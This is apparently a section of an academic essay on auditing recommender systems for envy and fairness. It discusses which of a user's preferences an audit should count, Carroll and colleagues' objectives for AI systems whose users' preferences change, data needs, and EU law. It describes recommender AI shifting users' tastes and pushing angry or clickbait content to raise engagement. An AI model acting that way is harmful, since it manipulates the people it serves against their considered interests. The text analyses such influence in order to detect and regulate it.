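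In *Equality of resources and the demands of authenticity*, Bou-Habib and Olsaretti (2016) see a deeper tension in Dworkin's work between making people bear the costs of their ambitions and wanting them to live by values that are really theirs. They think the only way to resolve it is to revise what equality of resources requires. The tension is milder for recommenders, because honouring Irene's considered wishes would take nothing away from other readers.

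### What people say they want from a feed

Some researchers have asked people about their feeds instead of relying only on clicks. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in early 2023. Participants rated posts chosen for them by the platform's algorithm and posts from their chronological timeline, and said whether they wanted to see each one. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts.

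Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by what people had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and hostile, but it may also have favoured views the readers already held. So stated preferences have biases of their own, and a feed built on them isn't necessarily the one people would choose after thinking it over.

This is good evidence that Irene's situation is common, at least for politics, but weaker evidence about what people would prefer on reflection. Participants reacted quickly to one post at a time, without learning how the algorithm had chosen it or what years of such posts might have done to their tastes. Their answers to "do you want to see this?" are still current preferences, stated rather than shown by clicks.

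*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to Frankfurt's idea. In an experiment with 6,488 people, one recommender served what participants actually preferred and another served what they ideally wanted to prefer. The second got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off, were more likely to think their time was well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. This suggests that people can say which of their preferences they would like a system to act on, and that they are happier when it does. But some may have named the ideals they thought they ought to have, and the experiment didn't test whether people would still hold those ideals after learning more or living with them for a few months.

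People also reveal what they think of their own habits when they choose to restrict them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them a tool for limiting their future screen time. The tool was optional, but it cut their use of social media and similar apps by 16%. In a model fitted to the results, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. A limit that someone sets and keeps to is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, but it shows only that they want less of something, not that they want a different stream.

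None of this measures envy, because no participant compared their own feed with another user's. A study closer to the test would give readers like Irene several weeks with each of two existing feeds, in random order. Researchers would explain how the service had chosen the articles and how the readers' habits had changed, and would wait until the readers had spent some time away from both feeds before asking which one they wanted. The trial could change their tastes, but the random order would let researchers measure by how much.

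### Whether reflection has a single outcome

Philosophers have attacked the idea that full information would settle what a person wants. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that no single point of view can take in what every possible life is like from the inside, because the experience of some lives depends on not having known other lives. If people instead sampled lives one after another, the order could affect their verdict. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that acquiring so much information would change someone's character, so it is unclear why the actual person should accept the advice of the person they would become.

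Both objections also apply, on a smaller scale, to feeds. In the worked example, changing only the order of the recommendations changed which item won. Irene might prefer whichever feed she tried last, calm or outrage.

But an audit needs much less from reflection than a theory of well-being does, because it only has to compare two existing streams. Irene envies Jonas by more than the tolerance whenever reflection leaves her valuing calm reports more than outrage by at least 0.09. The verdict is the same whether she ends up valuing them at 0.7 and 0.2 or at 0.5 and 0.3. If different but equally reasonable ways of reflecting put her on opposite sides of that threshold, the auditor should report that her endorsed preferences are unsettled, since a single number would hide the disagreement.

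### A reflecting self that the feed has shaped

When Irene reflects on her preferences, she relies on beliefs and standards that she partly got from her news feed. If the service influenced what she gets angry about, it may also have influenced what she considers a good reason for anger, and then her approval of her preferences would be no more independent of the service than her clicks are.

Everyone reflects using standards that other people helped shape, and a demand for standards free of all influence would rule out those learned from parents and teachers. The important question is how far one company controls what a user can draw on when reflecting. Irene can talk to friends, read other papers and try a different feed, while a user who can do none of these has less to draw on.

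An auditor could also look for this kind of influence directly. Suppose a service randomly assigns new users to different streams and asks them a year later whether they endorse their tastes. If nearly everyone does, regardless of stream, their approval is poor evidence that the streams suited them. If people assigned to streams of outrage disown their tastes much more often than people assigned to calm ones, their answers are useful evidence.

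Users' regret about a feed deserves more weight than their approval. A feed that shapes how its users reflect will probably make them more content with it, so those who still object do so despite this influence. Regret isn't conclusive evidence, because people may also claim to regret whatever their friends look down on.

### The auditor's own values

In every version of the test, the auditor has to decide which facts Irene should hear, how long she should think, and how much weight, w, to give a click she regrets. A test based on clicks alone doesn't require these choices. The service passes if w is 0.5 but fails if w is 0.4, because Irene's envy is then 0.07. An auditor who dislikes angry journalism could pick 0.4, tell Irene about its effects on sleep but not about the scandals it has exposed, and present the result as Irene's own considered view.

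Clayton's first-person test offers some protection, because under it people can complain only by standards they apply to their own lives. An auditor using the test couldn't declare Irene worse off if she is proud of her anger, but could still ask leading questions.

The same procedure can be tested on the opposite case, a reader with Jonas's feed who finds it soothing but is ashamed of having ignored an injustice in their own town and wishes they read angrier news. A fair procedure must be able to find that this reader envies Irene. If the auditor discounts guilty clicks on outrage but would not discount guilty clicks on calm, the test measures the auditor's taste in news. Publishing the questions, the facts supplied and the value of w before collecting any answers would let others check for this, and so would letting users decide how much their regretted clicks should count.

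## Auditing with several sets of preferences

If an auditor publishes w, the weight given to clicks that Irene regrets, others can check the calculation, but they may still deny that her regret should count at all. Initial, current and natural preferences raise similar disputes. An auditor could judge the same two streams by several sets of preferences and see whether the answers agree, without settling these disputes. A similar idea already exists for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change.

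### Normative ambiguity

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She then changes her mind some time later, telling it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both her earlier and her later instructions.

A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward with R_θ applied at every step, even when the person is in some other state. Bob's situation is normatively ambiguous because no single policy is optimal for both his original self and his converted one. If conversion only left him indifferent to conspiracy videos, showing him none would be optimal for both. So a change in preferences creates ambiguity only if no policy is optimal under both the old and new preferences.

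Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could maximise when preferences change:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock people in or make them miserable later |
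| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improvements that only the system could bring |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning beyond it | Can still change people, and makes the system less capable |
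| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

A myopic system isn't safe, as clickbait shows. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward than an honest headline, but it makes users lose faith in the recommendations, so later rewards fall. A system that looks only one step ahead picks clickbait every time, whereas one that plans further ahead would avoid it. Privileging one set of preferences can also be self-defeating. If the designer privileges Derek's ambition to be a poet, the system pushes him into a life he hates.

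Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective on the list either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. Their tiny examples are enough to prove that an objective can fail, but not to estimate how often it would.

### Unambiguous desirability

The last objective in the table rests on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ, and let π_noop be the policy of doing nothing. Then π is unambiguously desirable if

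EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

This condition allows influence only if the policy is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences θ the person could come to have. ParetoUD also requires that no other policy meeting the condition be better for one θ and at least as good for all the others. The other seven objectives can all select policies that violate the condition.

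In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies the condition, because his original self counts every conspiracy video as a loss of 100. If the system can also show him local news, worth 2 per report to his original self and 1 to his converted self, a feed of only local news satisfies it too. So does a feed with one conspiracy video for every fifty local reports, because his original self gains 100 from the fifty reports, which offsets the loss from the video. The condition ensures that no self would rather the system didn't exist, but it doesn't stop a company from bundling harmful content with enough useful content to offset the harm.

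For a music service, comparison with inaction is an even weaker test. When the system mistook Ana for a pop fan, her stream was worth 0.35 to her, which is poor but better than silence. She would prefer the stream to silence with any of the tastes she might develop, so it is unambiguously desirable. The no-envy test is stricter because it compares her stream with one the system already gives Ben.

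### A combined verdict

Replacing inaction with another user's stream in the condition just described gives a rule for envy. The rule combines that condition with the test by Do and colleagues. Neither paper contains the rule, and nobody appears to have tried it on a real service.

The auditor chooses a short list of judging preferences. For each set J on the list, E_J(m, n) is the amount by which user m, judging by J, would prefer n's stream to their own. The verdict on the pair is then

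- "envy" if E_J(m, n) > ε for every J;
- "no envy" if E_J(m, n) ≤ ε for every J;
- "depends on the standard" otherwise, with a statement of which sets found envy.

Each inequality uses one set of preferences on both sides, so the auditor never has to compare satisfaction across sets. The rule also removes the need to agree on how to weight the sets. If the verdict is the same under every set, it is also the same under any weighted average of them. If the verdicts differ, the result of averaging depends on the weights.

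In the worked example, user m's envy is 0.366 by initial preferences and −0.276 by current ones, so the verdict depends on the standard. An audit within the first five showings of A would have found envy by both. A company that keeps m on the same stream can therefore change the verdict from "envy" to "depends on the standard" by waiting, but it can't change it to "no envy" as long as the audit includes initial preferences.

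The results also depend on the set of preferences for the user whose stream the company corrected after ten showings of B. That user has no envy by initial preferences and envy of 0.276 by current ones. The auditor has to report which sets of preferences show envy, because the two users' results mean nearly opposite things. In m's case a fault persists and m's tastes have adapted to it, while in the other case the company has fixed the fault but the user's tastes haven't yet adjusted to the corrected stream.

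The job seeker, the music listener and the news reader come out as follows, with positive numbers for envy:

| User | Initial | Current | A further set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina (jobs) | 0.16 | −0.26 | natural: about 0.15 |
| Grace (music) | 0.20 | −0.79 | endorsed: −0.79 |
| Irene (news) | −0.18 | −0.18 | endorsed: 0.24 |

Dina's natural figure is an average over all the ways ten randomly drawn listings could have changed her interests, assuming that half the vacancies in her area are in engineering and half in administration. Irene's figures are based on the assumptions that outrage attracted her just as much before she joined and that clicks she regrets count for nothing.

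All three verdicts depend on which set of preferences the audit uses, but for different reasons. Dina envies Erik under her initial and natural preferences, but not under the preferences she developed on the site. Grace shows envy only under tastes she is glad to have outgrown. Irene shows envy only under the preferences she has on reflection, and that envy disappears if the clicks she regrets keep half their value.

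A user might also envy one person by their initial preferences and a different person by their current ones. No pair then gets a verdict of "envy", even though by each set of preferences the system already produces a better stream for someone else. An auditor should report such users separately.

### When the rule gives no verdict

A rule that returns "it depends" for Dina, Grace and Irene may seem useless. Economists have met the same difficulty. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed calling one option unambiguously better than another only if, among the choices that count, a person never picks the second when the first is available. Sugden reports in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that Bernheim accepts that this relation often fails to rank options unless the analyst narrows down which choices count.

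But these three cases are unrepresentative, because they were built to make the standards disagree. Misclassified Ana is more typical. Her envy of Ben, 0.10, is proportional to how much more she likes jazz than pop, so that preference would have to shrink by half to bring her envy within the tolerance of 0.05. After any smaller change, the audit finds envy under both her initial and her current preferences. If tastes for content are as stable as political attitudes were in most of the experiments, the standards will often agree, though nobody has measured how often.

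The length of the list matters a great deal because adding a set of preferences can turn a clear verdict into a split one but never the reverse. Carroll and colleagues require agreement among all reachable preferences, which would be unworkable here. If someone likes two items even slightly, a recommender in Dean and Morgenstern's model can make them prefer either one by showing it enough times, so every comparison between those items would split. A company that fears a finding of envy therefore has a reason to ask for a long list, and the auditor should settle the list before collecting any data.

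Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. In Bernheim's example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked inside, she would have picked the red box, which contains apples. Her choice with the boxes closed therefore doesn't count. Dina's current clicks rest on a similar misunderstanding if she stopped clicking on engineering jobs because the site led her to believe there were hardly any. The auditor could then drop those clicks from the list, and the remaining sets of preferences would all give the same result on envy.

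The economist Robert Sugden accepts this for cases like the boxes but objects when the mistake is less clear. In an experiment by Bernheim and others, people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its rate of return. For people who didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation based on the final payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are equally accurate, and that failing to understand the mathematics doesn't show which valuation was mistaken. By the same reasoning, an auditor may discard clicks that rest on a false belief about vacancies, but it would be much harder to justify discarding a reader's taste for outrage because the reader can't explain how a news feed works.

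Some splits will be statistical accidents. OCEF may correctly return either verdict when the true envy lies between zero and ε. If a user's envy is 0.03 by both initial and current preferences, an early audit could return "envy" and a later one "no envy", and the auditor would report a disagreement that doesn't exist. To prevent this, each audit would have to use ε as the dividing line for both verdicts, but some audits would then end without an answer.

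A regulator who must pass or fail a service still needs a rule for genuine splits. It could count a split against the company if the recommender caused the change in tastes, unless the users accept the change after learning how it happened. Grace's service would pass, and Dina's would fail at least until someone asked her whether she accepts the change. This seems a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it is another value judgment, and looking for agreement among standards was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

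### Auditing influence separately

An auditor could separate the two problems by publishing one report on envy, judged by users' current preferences, and another on how much the recommender changes those preferences. Carroll and colleagues proposed the second kind of audit in 2022, using their safe shifts as the standard, and wanted companies to run it before deploying a recommender.

A separate influence audit can catch a system that changes everyone in the same way, which an envy audit misses. It also doesn't require showing Ben's recommendations to Ana. But it flags harmless changes such as Grace's along with harmful ones, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

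The main problem with using two reports is that they don't show how influence and unfairness are connected. For m, they would find a large shift in tastes and no envy. They would find almost the same for a user who liked A slightly more than B from the start, since ten showings of A shift this user's tastes by about 24 degrees, compared with m's 26, and again there is no envy. Yet only m ever wanted what n was getting. Both reports would also miss Irene if the service never changed her tastes.

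### Comparing options instead of satisfaction

Sugden's own approach avoids judging preferences altogether. In *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004), he set out to defend consumer choice without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. His criterion is whether people can satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on at the time of choosing. He compares this to a 30-year-old picking a pension, who can tell that a larger pension is better without knowing whether they will want to spend it on a cruise or a home for stray dogs.

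Sugden doesn't discuss recommenders, but an auditor could apply the idea by checking whether Ana can get everything that Ben can. If the service lets any listener switch to any kind of stream, her options include his, whatever her tastes were or will become. Such an audit would examine menus, search tools and controls, and nobody would have to sit through another person's songs. It would also suit recommenders better than markets in one respect. In a market, one person's purchases can raise prices and shrink other people's options, whereas a music service can widen everyone's options at once. (A job site can't quite do this, because somebody else may take the vacancy.)

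Two people's sets of options are easiest to compare when one set contains the other. If Ana can get live recordings that Ben can't, and Ben can get interviews that Ana can't, the auditor needs another way to compare the sets, and preferences are the obvious candidate.

The audit also needs a definition of an option. Dina could have typed "engineer" into the search box on her first day. If that is enough to make engineering jobs an option for her, the site passes even though nine in ten of its recommendations to her were for administrative work. If it isn't, the auditor has to decide how hard an option can be to find and still count. Leaving this undefined is a serious gap, since people use recommenders because they can't search a whole catalogue themselves.

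The criterion's greatest weakness here is that it barely accounts for influence on preferences. Sugden pictures a "responsible agent" who regards all their future preferences as their own, even ones they would rather not have. On this view, if Dina loses interest in engineering, that is her own concern, as long as she can still find the jobs. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, Sugden (2007) even assigns positive value to opportunities that lead to a clear loss because the person's preferences keep changing.

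The economist Christian Schubert objected in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that people who are unsure of their future preferences may reasonably want to restrict their own choices. Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to an opportunity to do so, such as an option for Irene to permanently block outrage articles. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning: A Reply to Christian Schubert*, Sugden grants that some people want such restrictions but thinks these cases are exceptional. They look less exceptional among smartphone users, given how much an optional limit reduced screen time in the experiment by Allcott and others.

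Schubert would instead ask whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences. This is closer to what Dina lost, since the site gave her little chance to find out what engineering jobs might offer. Sugden answers that, on an ordinary shopping trip, most people would choose a well-stocked supermarket over a niche shop full of things they had never tried. Most listeners would probably choose the same way, but that doesn't help someone who learned from the shop itself what a shop normally stocks.

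Sugden has since conceded part of the point. He imagines residents of a small town who fear what a new hypermarket will do to their preferences but can't resist its prices. Its customers' new tastes might then spread to people who never shop there. Sugden admits that in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, he says little about the first problem and doesn't consider the second.

An options audit would still be a useful supplement, because it takes few resources and would show whether a service gives some users controls that others lack. It can't replace the envy test, since two people with identical controls may get very different recommendations.

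### Data an auditor would need

Judging envy by initial preferences requires recording them before they change. A service could show all new users the same broad sample in their first days and store their reactions. Each person's record would be very imprecise. After 100 recommendations from each of two streams, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.14 if rewards are simple likes, which is small enough to detect m's envy of 0.366 but not Ana's of 0.10. Pooling similar users reduces the error but can hide people with unusual tastes. New users also get a less personal service at first, and the company has to keep a revealing record of each of them for years.

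Measuring natural preferences requires a group that never gets personalised recommendations. The company should assign people to it at random when they join, since switching the algorithm off for established users didn't reverse its apparent effects in the experiment on X. If people's liking for a genre has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an average shift of 0.02 nine times in ten takes about 4,700 people in each group. The result is an average, so it could show that people like Dina usually stay interested in engineering, but not that Dina would have. People who dislike the unpersonalised feed may quit, and then the groups are no longer comparable.

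Such a group also raises an ethical problem, because its members may get worse recommendations for years so that an auditor can learn about everyone else. The auditor could address this by asking for their consent, but volunteers may differ from other users. The problem is less serious when nobody knows whether personalisation harms people, because the users who get it are then also part of an experiment whose effects nobody is measuring.

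Surveys after a delay can show whether a change in taste outlasts boredom or a passing mood, and whether people endorse it, but many people won't answer. If half respond and 60% of those approve of how their tastes have changed, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how the other half would have answered. The questions may also lead people to think the service has manipulated them, and learning that it has could distress them. Researchers can't withhold evidence of manipulation to avoid this, because people need it to give informed approval.

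The audit must be short enough not to change what it measures. In the worked example, with a step size of only 0.001, showing A 100 times in a row lowers m's envy by 0.06 and leaves a margin of about ±0.10 on the average reward. Extending the run to 400 showings halves the margin but lowers m's envy by 0.26, so the estimate becomes more precise but less relevant to the tastes m had at the start. Alternating the streams reduces the problem, and so does spreading the 400 showings over a hundred similar users. Spreading them changes each person's tastes less, but it needs more participants, and the verdict then applies to the group.

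### What European law makes possible

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of this access. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check compliance with the Act, which does not require companies to avoid envy. They can examine how a company assessed the risks of its recommender, but they don't have to show one user another user's recommendations.

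Article 40 is more useful because it allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request data that a platform doesn't publish. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 1 July 2025. Its examples of such data include histories of what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a feature. The histories could reveal a user's early tastes, and past tests might include a group without personalisation.

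The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that these rights cover only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as discrimination, threats to elections or serious harm to well-being. Dina's listings could qualify if women with her degree tend to get fewer engineering jobs than men do, and Irene's feed might qualify as a risk to well-being or public debate. Ana's pop songs probably wouldn't. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and can extend this. A company may object that the data doesn't exist, and no request can recover how new users reacted if nobody recorded it. Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal, though they may lead to stricter conditions, such as working inside a secure system.

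Article 40 only gives researchers access to data a company already holds. They need the company's cooperation or their own volunteers to run a present swap, keep new users on a plain feed, or survey people whose preferences the company has changed.

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered them that December. Researchers have struggled to get even public data. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting their access to it (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached their duty to give researchers access to public data.

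Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. People who choose that version probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would mislead. A researcher could recruit new users, ask a random half to switch to the version without profiling, and compare the groups later. Some would switch back, which would make any effect harder to detect. The version without profiling may still favour whatever is popular, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

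The EU's AI Act addresses influence directly, but only in severe cases. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a gradual shift from jazz to pop falls far short of that threshold. The ban also doesn't give auditors any new data, though evidence from an influence audit could support a complaint.

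Regulators have nevertheless begun to take a position on which preferences a recommender should follow. In the second half of 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaks the Digital Services Act by leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, some about weight loss or mental illness. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission also suggested regular testing of the algorithm, and that the findings don't prejudge the outcome.

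If the Commission wins, TikTok could no longer treat the time someone like Irene spends on a video as enough evidence that she wants more of the same. An envy audit that measured reward by viewing time would then use a standard the Commission had rejected for the feed itself. But explicit preferences are still current preferences, and a feed can change what people say they want as well as what they watch.
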